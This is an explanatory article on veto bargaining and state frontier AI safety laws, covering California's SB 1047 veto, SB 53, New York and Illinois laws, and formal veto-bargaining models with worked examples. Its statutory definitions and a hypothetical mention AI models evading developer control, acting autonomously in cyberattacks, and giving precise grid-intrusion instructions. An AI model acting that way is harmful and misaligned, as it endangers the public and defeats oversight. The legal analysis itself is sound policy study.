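# Veto bargaining and the drafting of frontier AI safety laws, from California's SB 1047 to its successors

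## What is a veto, and which frontier AI bills has it affected?

A veto is a chief executive's refusal to approve a bill that a legislature has passed. In an American state, the chief executive is the governor. After a veto, the existing law (the status quo) stays in force unless legislators pass the bill again with a larger majority. Political scientists call the resulting contest veto bargaining, in which one side writes the proposal and the other can only accept or reject it. Legislators who want the governor's signature have a reason to work out what the governor will accept and draft the bill to match, so the veto power can shape laws that are never vetoed.

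Since 2024, several American states have tried to write safety rules for the most capable AI models. The first big attempt was California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill from Wiener. New York and Illinois now have their own laws. In the autumn of 2026, Newsom proposed new state powers that partly resemble the bill he had vetoed.

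### How a bill becomes law in California

An ordinary bill reaches the governor after winning a majority of the full membership in both chambers of California's legislature, which means 21 of 40 votes in the Senate and 41 of 80 in the Assembly. Under Article IV, section 10 of the state constitution, reproduced in Justia's *California Constitution*, the governor can then sign the bill, return it unsigned to the chamber where it began, or do nothing, in which case it becomes law when the deadline passes. A California governor therefore can't block a bill by inaction, as a president sometimes can when Congress has adjourned. The written objections returned with a rejected bill are called the veto message.

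The governor normally has 12 days to act on a bill, but this deadline rarely applies to contested bills, because legislators tend to pass those in the last weeks of the legislative year. The legislature sits in two-year sessions. In the first, odd-numbered year, the governor has 30 days from the start of the recess to act on the remaining bills. In the second year, the deadline is 30 September. SB 1047 passed the two chambers in the second year of a session, on 28 and 29 August 2024. It reached Newsom on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, and he vetoed it on 29 September, one day before the deadline.

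The state constitution lets the governor reduce or strike individual spending items in a bill and approve the rest. The governor has no such power over a bill's other text, so a governor who likes most of an AI safety bill must still accept or reject all of it.

To override a veto, two-thirds of the members of each chamber (27 senators and 54 assembly members) must vote for the bill again. This almost never happens. In *Data on California Veto Overrides*, the Sacramento lobbyist Chris Micheli (2024) dates the last override of a whole bill to July 1979, when legislators restricted insurance sales by bank holding companies over Governor Jerry Brown's veto. The last override of any kind, on a single spending item, came in February 1980, so some accounts give 1979 and others 1980. Researchers for the state Senate later counted 8,710 vetoes over four decades without an override, according to the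 Los Angeles Times' *California Politics* (2021).

Legislators often have enough votes to override a veto. CalMatters (2024), a news organization that covers California's government, counted 189 vetoes that year out of 1,206 bills. Of the vetoed bills, 170 had passed both chambers with more than two-thirds support. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at several California universities, attributed legislators' restraint to party loyalty and self-protection, because a governor who loses an override vote is likely to veto more bills, especially those of the members who voted for the override. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, said some legislators are content to let the governor kill a bill that they did not want to be seen voting against. If Kousser is right, a lopsided vote for a bill overstates how much the legislature wants it.

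Wiener told CalMatters that the legislature should be willing to override a veto now and then. But he described the prevailing attitude in the Capitol as "work things out ahead of time", which is a fair summary of how bargaining works when nobody expects an override.

*California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) gives the final votes on SB 1047 as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. The Senate vote was large enough to override a veto, but the Assembly vote was six short. Even if the legislature had been more willing to override vetoes, Wiener would have had to win over six Assembly members who had voted no or had not voted.

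### Why a vetoed bill comes back under a new number

Once a governor has returned a bill, legislators can vote only on the text they already passed. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), the official list of vetoed Senate bills, prints the same yes-or-no question under each one: shall the bill "become a law notwithstanding the objections of the Governor?" An author who wants to compromise with the governor therefore has to use a different bill.

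Capitol Weekly's *Considering vetoed bills in California* (2025) explains that the legislature's rules allow 60 days to take up a veto, not counting recesses. After a veto in the first year of a session, that window runs into the following January or February. In the second year, legislators are in recess after a veto and would have to call themselves back to Sacramento before the session expires on 30 November. The constitution also bars both chambers from passing most new bills after 31 August of an even-numbered year, so Wiener had no ordinary way to send Newsom a revised bill in autumn 2024.

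The legislature never voted on whether to override the veto. CalMatters' tracking page, *SB 1047*, still lists the bill as failed, with consideration of the veto pending. SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025, according to BillTrack50, as a new bill in a new session, so it had to go through committees and floor votes from the beginning. A series like this one, in which a revised bill on the same subject follows a veto, is called a veto chain.

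### What counts as a frontier model, and as a catastrophic risk

"Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Companies need to be able to check whether a legal definition applies before they start work, so these bills mainly define frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them. Training is the process of adjusting a model's internal numbers by exposing it to data.

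The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those in later rounds of training. A foundation model learns from a broad data set, produces general-purpose output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Most of the statute's heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

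The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) used the same figure of 10^26 to define a "covered model", but also required that the computing cost more than $100 million. New York's bill started with both tests. The final version adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Computing power is only a proxy for how dangerous a model might be, and the dispute over SB 1047 was partly about whether it is a good one.

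Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning in SB 53 than the phrase suggests, and the definition has two parts. The first is scale: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The second is the route by which the harm comes about, and the statute lists only these:

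- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk has to satisfy both parts of the definition, so a model that helps a fraudster steal $2 billion does not count if the fraudster was in charge throughout. Illinois appears to have followed a similar pattern. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the state's definition as covering mass casualties or property damage through weapons assistance, autonomous attacks or escape from the developer's control.

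The counterpart in SB 1047, "critical harm", had a lower money threshold of $500 million. It was also broader for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, since it covered a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" the attack.

### Two kinds of law and one attack on a power grid

Frontier AI bills come in two broad kinds. A liability-focused bill sets a duty of care for developers and lets the state sue when a breach of that duty causes or threatens serious harm. A transparency-focused bill requires developers to publish safety plans, follow them, and report incidents. SB 1047 was mainly a liability bill and SB 53 is mainly a transparency bill, but SB 1047 would also have required developers to publish their plans, and SB 53 has penalties.

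Suppose a company with $1 billion in annual revenue spends $200 million on computing to train a model that is well over the threshold. A stranger gets the model to give precise instructions, not otherwise available to the public, for breaking into a power grid's control systems. The stranger follows them, and the attack ruins equipment and other property worth $2 billion.

Before the attack, SB 1047 would have required the company to take reasonable care that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of this kind of harm. The company would have had to test for the danger before release and install safeguards, and it could not lawfully have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. If a violation posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, could have sued before anyone was hurt.

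SB 53 requires the company to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, to comply with that framework, and to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. The law sets no level of risk above which a company must hold a model back, but if the company's own framework sets one, the company must follow it.

After the attack, the attorney general could have sued under SB 1047, arguing that the company had not taken reasonable care. The judge would have considered, among other things, how the company's safety plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. For a first violation, the civil penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, or $20 million here. The court could also have awarded damages, which could have been far larger than the penalty because the attack ruined $2 billion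 of property.

SB 53 probably does not cover the attack. A human directed it, and the law counts a cyberattack only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. It counts expert-level help only for the four classes of weapon. The company would most likely not even have to report the attack.

SB 53 would apply if the model planned and carried out the attack by itself. The company would then have to report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and if it discovered an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The violations are failing to publish or report what the law requires, making false or misleading statements, and breaking the company's own framework. Causing a blackout is not a violation, so a company that had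 committed none of these violations would owe nothing under SB 53, however large the damage.

Neither text displaces the rest of the law, so the grid's owner could still sue for ordinary negligence in either scenario, though the suit might fail.

### The bills in order

SB 1047 is the only bill in this group that a governor vetoed outright. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act only after legislators agreed to rewrite it in the next session through a chapter amendment. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires a yearly third-party audit, which SB 1047 had included and SB 53 left out. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so the liability-focused approach has yet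 to become law in any of these states.

- 28–29 August 2024: The California Assembly and then the Senate passed SB 1047.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoed SB 1047.
- June 2025: An expert group set up after the veto published its report on frontier AI policy, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* treats as a step toward the new bill.
- June 2025: New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act.
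- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, a year to the day after the veto.
- 19 December 2025: Hochul signed the RAISE Act, with the rewrite still to come.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signed the rewrite, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
- 6 July 2026: Pritzker signed SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.
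- September 2026: Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, as reported in LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).
- 18 November 2026: Newsom released recommendations for independent safety testing and a state power to order emergency shutdowns, which Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) traces to the September order.

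## How can a veto power shape a bill that is never vetoed?

Newsom signed SB 53, but Wiener wrote it knowing that Newsom could veto it, as he had vetoed SB 1047. Political scientists usually analyse veto bargaining with a take-it-or-leave-it model that Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published in 1978. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) applies the model to American presidents, and it works the same way for governors.

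### Who moves when, and what each side wants

In a model of veto bargaining, each possible law is a point on a scale, with higher values for stricter laws. The legislature's ideal point (the policy it likes best) is c, and the governor's is p. The existing law, or status quo, is q. Each side likes a law less the further it is from that side's ideal point. If the law ends up at x, the legislature's utility (a number for how much it likes the result) is −|x − c|, and the governor's is −|x − p|.

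The two sides then act in a fixed order:

1. The legislature passes a bill, b, or leaves the existing law alone.
2. The governor signs the bill, which makes it law, or vetoes it.
3. After a veto, the legislature votes on an override. If the vote succeeds, b becomes law. If it fails, q stays in force.

The basic version assumes complete information, meaning that everyone knows everyone else's ideal point. It also treats the legislature as a single actor. Cameron and McCarty prefer to treat c as the median member's ideal point, though they note that other scholars would use a party leader's. The single scale is also a simplification, because a real AI safety bill bundles several provisions that a governor may like or dislike separately.

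The model is solved by backward induction, which starts with the last decision and works back. The last decision belongs to the override pivot, the legislator whose vote decides whether an override succeeds. If the governor wants a weaker law than the legislature does, and the members are ordered from the one who wants the weakest law to the one who wants the strictest, the pivot is a third of the way along. That member and everyone on the stricter side make up the two-thirds needed to override. If the pivot's ideal point, o, is above q, the pivot will vote to override a veto of any bill between q and 2o − q. The upper limit is as far above o as q is below it.

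The governor will sign any bill that is at least as good for the governor as the existing law. These bills make up the acceptance set, which runs from q to 2p − q when p is above q, and from 2p − q to q when p is below q. Cameron and McCarty assume that the governor will also sign any bill that would survive a veto, because losing an override vote would hurt the governor at least slightly.

The legislature can now choose the bill it likes best from everything that the governor would sign. If c is higher than both o and p, and at least one of those two is higher than q, the bill is:

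b* = min{c, max{2o − q, 2p − q}}

The legislature therefore passes the strictest law that either the governor or the pivot will tolerate, but never one stricter than it wants.

### A worked example

Let the existing law be at 0, the legislature's ideal point at 10 and the governor's at 4. If the governor had no veto, the legislature would enact 10. A governor with a veto will reject any bill more than 4 units from their ideal point, because the existing law is closer. The acceptance set therefore runs from 0 to 8, so the legislature passes a bill at 8 and the governor signs it.

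Adding an override pivot at 3 doesn't change the outcome, because the pivot would support an override only for bills up to 6, and the governor already accepts bills up to 8. A pivot at 5 would support an override for bills up to 10, so the legislature passes a bill at 10. The governor prefers the existing law but signs the bill because a veto would fail.

In the first case, the governor gains nothing over the old law, because a law at 8 is exactly as far from the governor's ideal point as the old law at 0. McCarty and Poole (1995), in *Veto Power and Legislation*, take this as a sign of how little influence a veto confers by itself. But without a veto, the governor would have got a law at 10, which is 2 units worse.

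The governor signs a bill that brings no gain, which may seem odd. *Veto Games* (Miller 2000) avoids the tie by having the legislature stop just short of the limit, at 7.99, for example. Real people may want more than such a small gain. In laboratory experiments on a related problem, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Players often refuse stingy offers that would leave them slightly better off, and proposers tend to offer more than the theory predicts. Cameron and McCarty warn that the ultimatum game differs from veto bargaining in important ways, and they knew of little or no experimental work on vetoes.

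The existing law matters as much as anyone's ideal point. In the table, the governor stays at 4, the legislature at 10 and the pivot at 3, and only the existing law, q, changes.

| Existing law | Bills the governor prefers or finds equally good | Bill the legislature passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 0 to 8 | none |

The more content a governor is with the existing law, the more leverage the governor has, because fewer bills would be acceptable replacements. The last row also shows what happens after the legislature enacts its bill at 8. That bill becomes the new status quo and stays in place until somebody's preferences change, because the governor rejects anything stricter and the legislature wants nothing weaker.

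A veto is also much better for limiting change than for demanding more of it. If the governor's ideal point were 12 instead of 4, the legislature would still pass 10. The governor could threaten to hold out for 12, but the legislature would have no reason to believe the threat, because a veto would leave the governor with 0 instead of 10.

A governor might get a better bill by making a threat that would be damaging to abandon. Suppose the governor publicly promises to veto anything other than a bill at 4, and breaking the promise would do as much damage as moving the law 3 units in the wrong direction. The governor will now sign nothing above 5, so the legislature passes 5. If the damage were equal to 4 units or more, the legislature would have to pass 4, and the governor would in effect be writing the bill. McCarty and Poole looked for this effect in Congress. They reasoned that popular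 presidents' threats should be more credible because these presidents have more of a reputation to lose, but found no good evidence that popular presidents got more favourable bills.

### Why the number of vetoes reveals so little

In the model, the legislature never passes a bill that the governor would veto, but the veto power still changes the law, from 10 to 8 in the example. Cameron and McCarty conclude that nobody can infer the strength of a veto power from how often executives use it.

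Suppose one governor has an ideal point at 4 and another has one at 7. The first would accept nothing above 8, so the legislature passes a bill at 8. The second would accept anything up to 14, so the legislature passes its favourite bill, at 10. Neither governor vetoes anything, but only the first has affected the law. To tell the two cases apart, an observer would need to know what the legislature would have passed without the threat of a veto.

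This works only if legislators look ahead. Miller compares legislators who do with those who pass whatever they like best. In the example, a legislature that doesn't look ahead passes 10, the governor vetoes it, the pivot at 3 refuses to override, and the law stays at 0, even though both sides would have preferred 6. Miller finds that legislators who look ahead pass fewer bills but are more likely to succeed in changing the law.

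Vetoes do occur, contrary to the complete-information model's prediction. Cameron reports in *The Presidential Veto* that presidents vetoed about 2 percent of the bills Congress passed between 1945 and 1992. For very important bills, the rate was as high as 20 percent when the president's opponents controlled Congress. The usual explanation is that legislators are unsure what the executive will accept. SB 1047 was also vetoed, so the model can't fully explain what happens in California. It is more useful for explaining a bill like SB 53, which the governor signed.

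### Would it help the governor to refuse the first offer?

In a 2002 paper, the political scientist David Primo showed that under complete information, a governor can't get a better bill the next year, say one at 6, by vetoing a bill at 8. The legislature makes the same offer however many rounds there are, and the governor accepts it.

Suppose there are two years and the governor vetoes the bill at 8 in the first. The legislature faces the same problem in the second year as it would if that were the only year, so it offers 8 again. The governor gets a year of the old law at 0 and a year of the new law at 8, each 4 units from the governor's preferred policy. Signing in the first year would also have given the governor two years at a distance of 4, so the veto gains nothing.

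The governor's patience makes no difference either. Let δ be the weight the governor gives the second year relative to the first. A governor who accepts a bill b in the first year lives with it for both years, so the utility of accepting is −(1 + δ)|p − b|. The utility of a veto is −(1 + δ)|p − q|, because the second year's law will be no better for the governor than q. The factor (1 + δ) cancels out, so the governor makes the same choice as in a single round.

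The same argument covers any fixed number of rounds. Games with no final round are often different, because players can sustain many bargains by threatening to punish each other later. Primo's result still holds without a final round, because neither side can impose anything worse than the status quo on the other. The legislature can decline to make an offer and the governor can decline to accept one, but either refusal only leaves the status quo in place, which each side can already count on. Cameron and McCarty report that adding an override vote to a two-round version does not change the result.

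Primo suggested that term limits may therefore have little effect on a president's veto power, since the number of bills the president has left to consider doesn't matter. The result makes California's veto chain from SB 1047 to SB 53 harder to explain. If everyone had known where Newsom stood, the first bill would have been acceptable to him, and a veto would have won him no concessions in the second. A theory in which vetoes do win concessions needs another assumption, and the main candidate is uncertainty about the executive's position.

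### Does veto power move policy in practice?

Cameron points out that every president has had a veto, so researchers can't test its effect by comparing presidents who have one with presidents who don't. They have to look for indirect evidence.

McCarty and Poole used roll-call votes to place about 5,000 successful congressional proposals from 1961 to 1986 on a liberal–conservative scale. They put the president, the member who made each proposal and the law it would replace on the same scale. The model predicts that Congress will make concessions only when the proposer is further from the president than the existing law is. The results looked roughly as predicted. Where the model predicted concessions, a proposal's distance from the president depended heavily on where the existing law was and hardly at all on what the proposer wanted.

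The model did worse when McCarty and Poole estimated from the data which proposals belonged in the group with concessions. The model's rule had put 778 proposals there, but the new estimate put only 156. Even in that smaller group, the proposer's own preferences mattered and the concessions were smaller than the model predicted. McCarty and Poole concluded that the theory's basic structure holds up but that it exaggerates how far Congress gives way. However, their data include amendments, some of them probably too minor to provoke a veto of the whole bill, which could make concessions look rarer than they are on the bills that presidents care about.

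Spending bills allow a cleaner test because their policies are already measured in dollars. Cameron and McCarty describe a 1988 study by Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins, who found that the veto gives presidents a lot of power when they want to spend less than Congress does, but much less power when they want to spend more. This is the same asymmetry as in the example, where a governor at 4 could weaken a bill but a governor at 12 couldn't strengthen one.

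States have different override rules, so they can provide some of the variation that presidents can't. A study summarised by PoliSciData compared governors' budget requests with the budgets that legislatures enacted from 1987 to 2011. Governors got more of what they asked for in states where an override takes a larger majority. Those states may differ in other ways too, but the effect is in the direction the model predicts. Together, these studies make it likely that the power to veto moves policy towards the executive, but they don't show how far it would move an AI safety bill.

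### The argument about override rates

Overrides follow directly from vetoes, so a good theory of vetoes should also predict how override votes turn out. Martin (2012), in *Testing Theories of Congressional—Presidential Interaction with Veto Override Rates*, derived such predictions from several leading models, including ones that allow for uncertainty, and compared them with presidential vetoes from 1973 to 2008. The support was weak, and Martin concluded that the models were incomplete.

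Cameron (2012), in *Vetoes, Bargaining, and Boundary Conditions*, replied that the test had mixed up three situations:

- If the president is more opposed to the bill than any likely override pivot, Congress is really bargaining with the pivot. It writes a bill that might just survive a veto, and about half of overrides should succeed.
- If every likely pivot is more opposed than the president, Congress is bargaining with the president. A bill written to satisfy the president has no chance of winning an override after a veto, so the success rate should be about zero.
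- If it isn't clear which of them is more opposed, the rate should fall somewhere between zero and a half.

Martin's test assumed the first situation in every case. Cameron argued that real vetoes almost certainly come from all three, so the overall rate should be lower than Martin's version of the theory predicted, as it was.

This is a good defence of the theory against Martin's test, but it isn't evidence for the theory, because almost any override rate up to a half would fit some mixture of the three situations, and the actual mixture is unknown. Cameron proposed sorting vetoes by situation and testing each group separately. He guessed that the models would pass, but did not carry out the test. Martin replied in the same issue of the journal.

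The historical override rates are not directly comparable. McCarty and Poole count 1,448 regular vetoes between 1789 and 1992, of which Congress overrode 104, or 7 percent. Cameron gives a success rate of about 45 percent for the post-war period, but that is a share of override attempts, which Congress rarely makes on minor bills.

California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than four decades, so legislators apparently have to satisfy the governor.

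### Could the legislature have overridden the veto of SB 1047?

The recorded votes make an override look almost possible. LegiScan's *Votes* shows that SB 1047 first passed the Senate on 21 May 2024 by 32 to 1, with seven senators not voting. The final votes came in August, after the Assembly amended the bill.

| Vote in 2024 | Yes | No | Needed for an override | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
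| Senate, 21 May | 32 | 1 | 27 | +5 |
| Assembly, 28 August | 48 | 16 | 54 | −6 |
| Senate, 29 August | 30 | 9 | 27 | +3 |

The Assembly was the obstacle. If its 80 members are ranked from most to least favourable to the bill, the pivot is the 54th. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the Assembly, so not voting has the same effect as voting no, but it reveals less about what a member wants. The bill-tracking site FastDemocracy lists 15 members as not voting, and some of them may have supported the bill. The final count therefore doesn't prove that the Assembly was six supporters short of 54.

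A bigger problem is that legislators who vote to pass a bill won't necessarily vote to override its veto. In the basic model, a vote to pass nearly guarantees a vote to override, because legislators care only about where the law ends up. But in an override vote, Democrats who had voted for SB 1047 would also have had to weigh loyalty to a governor of their own party and the risk to their other bills, the two motives that Schnur described.

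In the worked example, with the pivot at 5, the legislature could pass 10 and ignore the governor. Suppose, though, that voting to override hurts the pivot as much as moving the law 3 units in the wrong direction. The pivot's policy preferences haven't changed, but the pivot will now support an override only for bills up to 7. Since the governor accepts bills up to 8, the threat of an override no longer helps the legislature, and it goes back to passing 8.

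Some members of Congress vote one way on passing a bill and the other way on overriding its veto. Cameron describes research by the political scientist Keith Krehbiel, who compared the two votes on the same bills. The members most likely to switch were those near the override pivot, who were close to indifferent about the bill in the first place. They are also the easiest members for a president to win over, and their votes decide whether the override succeeds.

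Defying a governor seems to have very serious consequences for California legislators, since they so often have the votes to override a veto and don't use them. For a bill like SB 1047, the override pivot effectively drops out of the formula, leaving b* = min{c, 2p − q}. An author who wants a stricter law than the governor does can look up the status quo, q, but will find it harder to estimate the governor's ideal point, p.

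## Why do vetoes happen, and what should the next bill look like?

The usual explanation for vetoes is that legislators are unsure of the governor's position, but some political scientists argue that legislators often know a veto is coming and want it, because it makes the governor look bad to voters. The next bill should be weaker if legislators misjudged the governor, but they have little reason to change the bill if they wanted the veto.

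### Gambling on what the governor will sign

To produce vetoes in the worked example, we only need to make the legislature unsure which of two types of governor it faces. The existing law is still at 0 and the legislature's ideal point is still at 10. An accommodating governor has an ideal point at 4 and will sign any bill up to 8, while a recalcitrant governor has an ideal point at 2 and will sign nothing above 4. The governor knows their own type, but the legislature knows only that the governor is recalcitrant with probability 0.3. The legislature can't override a veto.

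If the legislature has one chance to pass a bill, it should choose either a bill at 4, which both types of governor would sign, or one at 8, which only the accommodating type would sign. A bill at 6 is as likely to be vetoed as a bill at 8, and the legislature would gain less if it were signed.

- A bill at 4 always becomes law, so the legislature's utility is −6.
- A bill at 8 becomes law with probability 0.7, for a utility of −2. Otherwise the law stays at 0, for a utility of −10. The expected utility is −2 − 8(0.3) = −4.4, because a veto costs the legislature 8 units and happens three times in ten.

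The legislature therefore offers 8 and accepts a 30 percent risk of a veto, which is a good decision even if a veto follows.

Cameron and McCarty, who call the two types moderate and extreme, give the general rule. If the legislature wants a stricter law than either type would sign, it should gamble when the probability of the recalcitrant type is below (a − r)/(a − q), where a is the accommodating governor's ideal point, r is the recalcitrant governor's, and q is the status quo. Here the threshold is (4 − 2)/(4 − 0), or 0.5.

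Uncertainty alone isn't enough to cause a veto. If the legislature's ideal point were 6, it would lose only 2 units by playing it safe, and gambling would be worthwhile only if the probability of the recalcitrant type were below one third. If its ideal point were 4, both types would sign its favourite bill, so it would have no reason to gamble. Cameron and McCarty therefore predict more vetoes when the two sides are likely to be further apart.

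### What changes when a second bill is possible

Legislatures can usually try again after a veto, though the session may end or other bills may take up the time. Suppose the probability that no second bill arrives is 0.5, and that both sides care only about where the law ends up, not how long it takes to get there.

If a veto convinces the legislature that the governor is recalcitrant, its second bill will be at 4, the strictest that a recalcitrant governor would sign. But 4 is also exactly what an accommodating governor wants. An accommodating governor therefore has a reason to veto the first bill and pass for recalcitrant. The legislature has to allow for this when it writes the first bill:

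1. An accommodating governor who vetoes the first bill has an even chance of a law at 4 (utility 0) or at 0 (utility −4). The expected utility of the veto is −2.
2. Signing a first bill at b gives the same governor −(b − 4), which is at least −2 only if b is 6 or less. The strictest first bill that an accommodating governor will reliably sign is therefore 6.
3. A recalcitrant governor, who signs nothing above 4, vetoes a bill at 6.
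4. A veto now shows that the governor is recalcitrant. The legislature offers 4 if it gets a second chance, and the governor signs.

The legislature's expected utility is 0.7(−4) + 0.3[0.5(−6) + 0.5(−10)] = −5.2. This is better than the −6 from offering 4 at the start, and better than the −5.6 it could get at most by insisting on 8. Accommodating governors would not always sign a bill at 8. If they did, the legislature would conclude from a veto that the governor was recalcitrant and offer a bill at 4, so accommodating governors would do better to veto. They would sign the bill at 8 at most four times in seven.

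The first bill has fallen from 8 to 6 before any veto. The prospect of a successor weakens the first bill because the governor can wait for the next one. The legislature would be better off, at −4.4 instead of −5.2, if it could commit to never trying again. Comparing a vetoed bill with its successor can therefore miss part of the veto power's effect. In the example, that comparison captures only the drop from 6 to 4, although the legislature had already given up 2 units in the first bill.

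The outcome depends on how likely the second bill is:

| Probability that no second bill arrives | First bill | Probability of a veto | Second bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.3 | none |
| 0.75 | 7 | 0.3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.3 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 0.6 | 8 |

The last row breaks the pattern. When a second bill is very likely, the legislature would have to go down to 5 to be sure that an accommodating governor would sign. It does better to insist on 8 and accept more vetoes. Accommodating governors sometimes veto the bill and sometimes sign it, so a veto leaves the legislature unsure which type it faces, and it proposes 8 again.

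Cameron's own model has a range of possible types instead of two. Some presidents veto a bill they prefer to the existing law because they hope for a better one. Cameron and McCarty call this a strategic veto. Cameron argues that important bills are more likely to return after a veto because they have powerful backers. His model predicts that these bills will attract more vetoes, come back with smaller concessions and face a higher risk of a second veto, much as in the last row of the table. It also predicts fewer vetoes of important bills at the end of a session, when a president has no later version to wait for.

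### Vetoing one bill to get a better deal on another

Governors deal with legislators on many subjects, so a veto of one bill can change what legislators write in another. Cameron and McCarty describe McCarty's 1997 model of this. Suppose the legislature plans two bills on separate subjects, each with the same numbers as before, and the second is certain to arrive. Only an accommodating governor would sign a first bill above 4, so after a signature the legislature will propose 8 on the second subject. After a veto, the legislature may believe the governor is recalcitrant and propose 4 instead, which an accommodating governor would prefer to 8 by 4 units. Signing a first bill above 4 gains an accommodating governor less than that, so the legislature's best plan is to pass 4 first and wait until the second bill to risk a veto by proposing 8.

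McCarty's model therefore predicts a honeymoon, in which executives get friendlier bills early in their terms. He found that Congress's support for presidents declined over time when the other party controlled Congress, but not when the president's own party did. The model predicts this difference because a reputation for toughness is worth less when the two sides already want similar laws. Such a reputation may also be worth less to a California governor whose own party controls the legislature.

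### Could the next bill be stronger?

Most models of repeated veto bargaining stop after two rounds. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) lets the legislature keep making offers indefinitely and assumes that both sides are patient. Ali and colleagues find that the legislature can start with a strict bill and quickly retreat, a pattern they call skimming. Economists have shown something similar in sales, where a seller who can't commit to a high price may end up charging little more than the least eager buyer would pay, because patient buyers wait for the price to fall.

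But they also find that the legislature can sometimes start with a weak bill and follow a veto with a stronger one, which they call leapfrogging. In an example with different numbers, the recalcitrant governor is at 4 and the accommodating one at 7, with the legislature still at 10 and the existing law at 0. The recalcitrant governor would now sign anything up to 8, and the accommodating one would sign 10.

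The legislature first passes a bill just below 4. A recalcitrant governor signs it because it is nearly ideal for them. An accommodating governor vetoes it, expecting a bill at 10 to follow, because 10 is slightly closer to their ideal of 7. The legislature learns from the veto that the governor is accommodating, so it passes 10 and has no reason to moderate it. If the probability of the accommodating type is above two thirds, the legislature does better on average with this plan than with a bill at 8 that both types would sign.

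Leapfrogging works because a governor can dislike a bill for being too weak, whereas a buyer never objects to a low price. So uncertainty about the governor doesn't always lead to a weaker second bill. In Ali and colleagues' model, the same preferences can support more than one pattern of bargaining, and which one occurs may depend on the norms between the two branches. Under norms that favour the executive, a legislature that can make repeated offers may do worse than one that can make only one, as in the example where its expected utility fell from −4.4 to −5.2.

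### What happened after real vetoes

In *Veto Bargaining*, Cameron (2000) tested the idea of bargaining through successive bills on the 434 vetoes by American presidents between 1945 and 1992. Most vetoed bills did not come back. In his later summary, Cameron reports that repeated bargaining was mostly confined to the most consequential legislation and that a veto generally killed a lesser bill. He suggests that Congress has too little time for debate and votes to take up a minor bill twice.

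Congress often made concessions in the vetoed bills that it passed again. Wikisum's *Cameron*, a set of anonymous student notes on the book, puts the share at 80 percent. That figure leaves out the bills that Congress dropped, so it isn't the share of all vetoes that won a concession.

Cameron first looked for concessions in the legislative histories of the bills, which were sometimes ambiguous. In a later chapter, *Testing the Models*, he estimated them from votes. This assumes that members vote for whichever is closer to their ideal point, the bill or the existing law. If the existing law is at 0, a bill at 8 wins everyone above 4, and a bill at 4 wins everyone above 2. A concession from 8 to 4 should bring over the members between 2 and 4. Cameron compared the votes on the first bill and its successor to estimate which way the policy had moved, and how far. The results confirmed that concessions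 were an important part of veto bargaining. However, anything else that won over those members, such as pressure from party leaders, would also look like a concession.

In *The Bait and Switch*, Jarvis (2016) followed 54 bills that President Clinton threatened to veto, counting each year's linked budget bills as one. Clinton vetoed 24 of them. Congress dropped the subject in 14 of those cases. It gave ground in the other ten, compromising with Clinton in eight and giving in completely in two.

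These records support the prediction that a successor bill will be weaker. They are less useful for explaining the first veto, because legislators might compromise later whether or not they had expected it.

### Vetoes meant for voters

In 2001, Tim Groseclose and McCarty published a model in which the legislature knows exactly what the president will accept and sends a bill to be vetoed anyway. Voters know only roughly what the president wants, so a veto of a popular bill can persuade them that the president is more extreme than they thought. Groseclose and McCarty call this a blame game.

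Cameron and McCarty set out a simple version, which works the same way for a governor. Each side cares about the law and about the governor's reputation with voters. Let D be the distance that voters expect between the governor's ideal point and their own. If the law ends up at x, the utilities are:

- legislature: −λ_C|x − c| + (1 − λ_C)D
- governor: −λ_P|x − p| − (1 − λ_P)D

Each λ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that one side puts on policy. The legislature gains and the governor loses when voters think the governor's views are far from their own.

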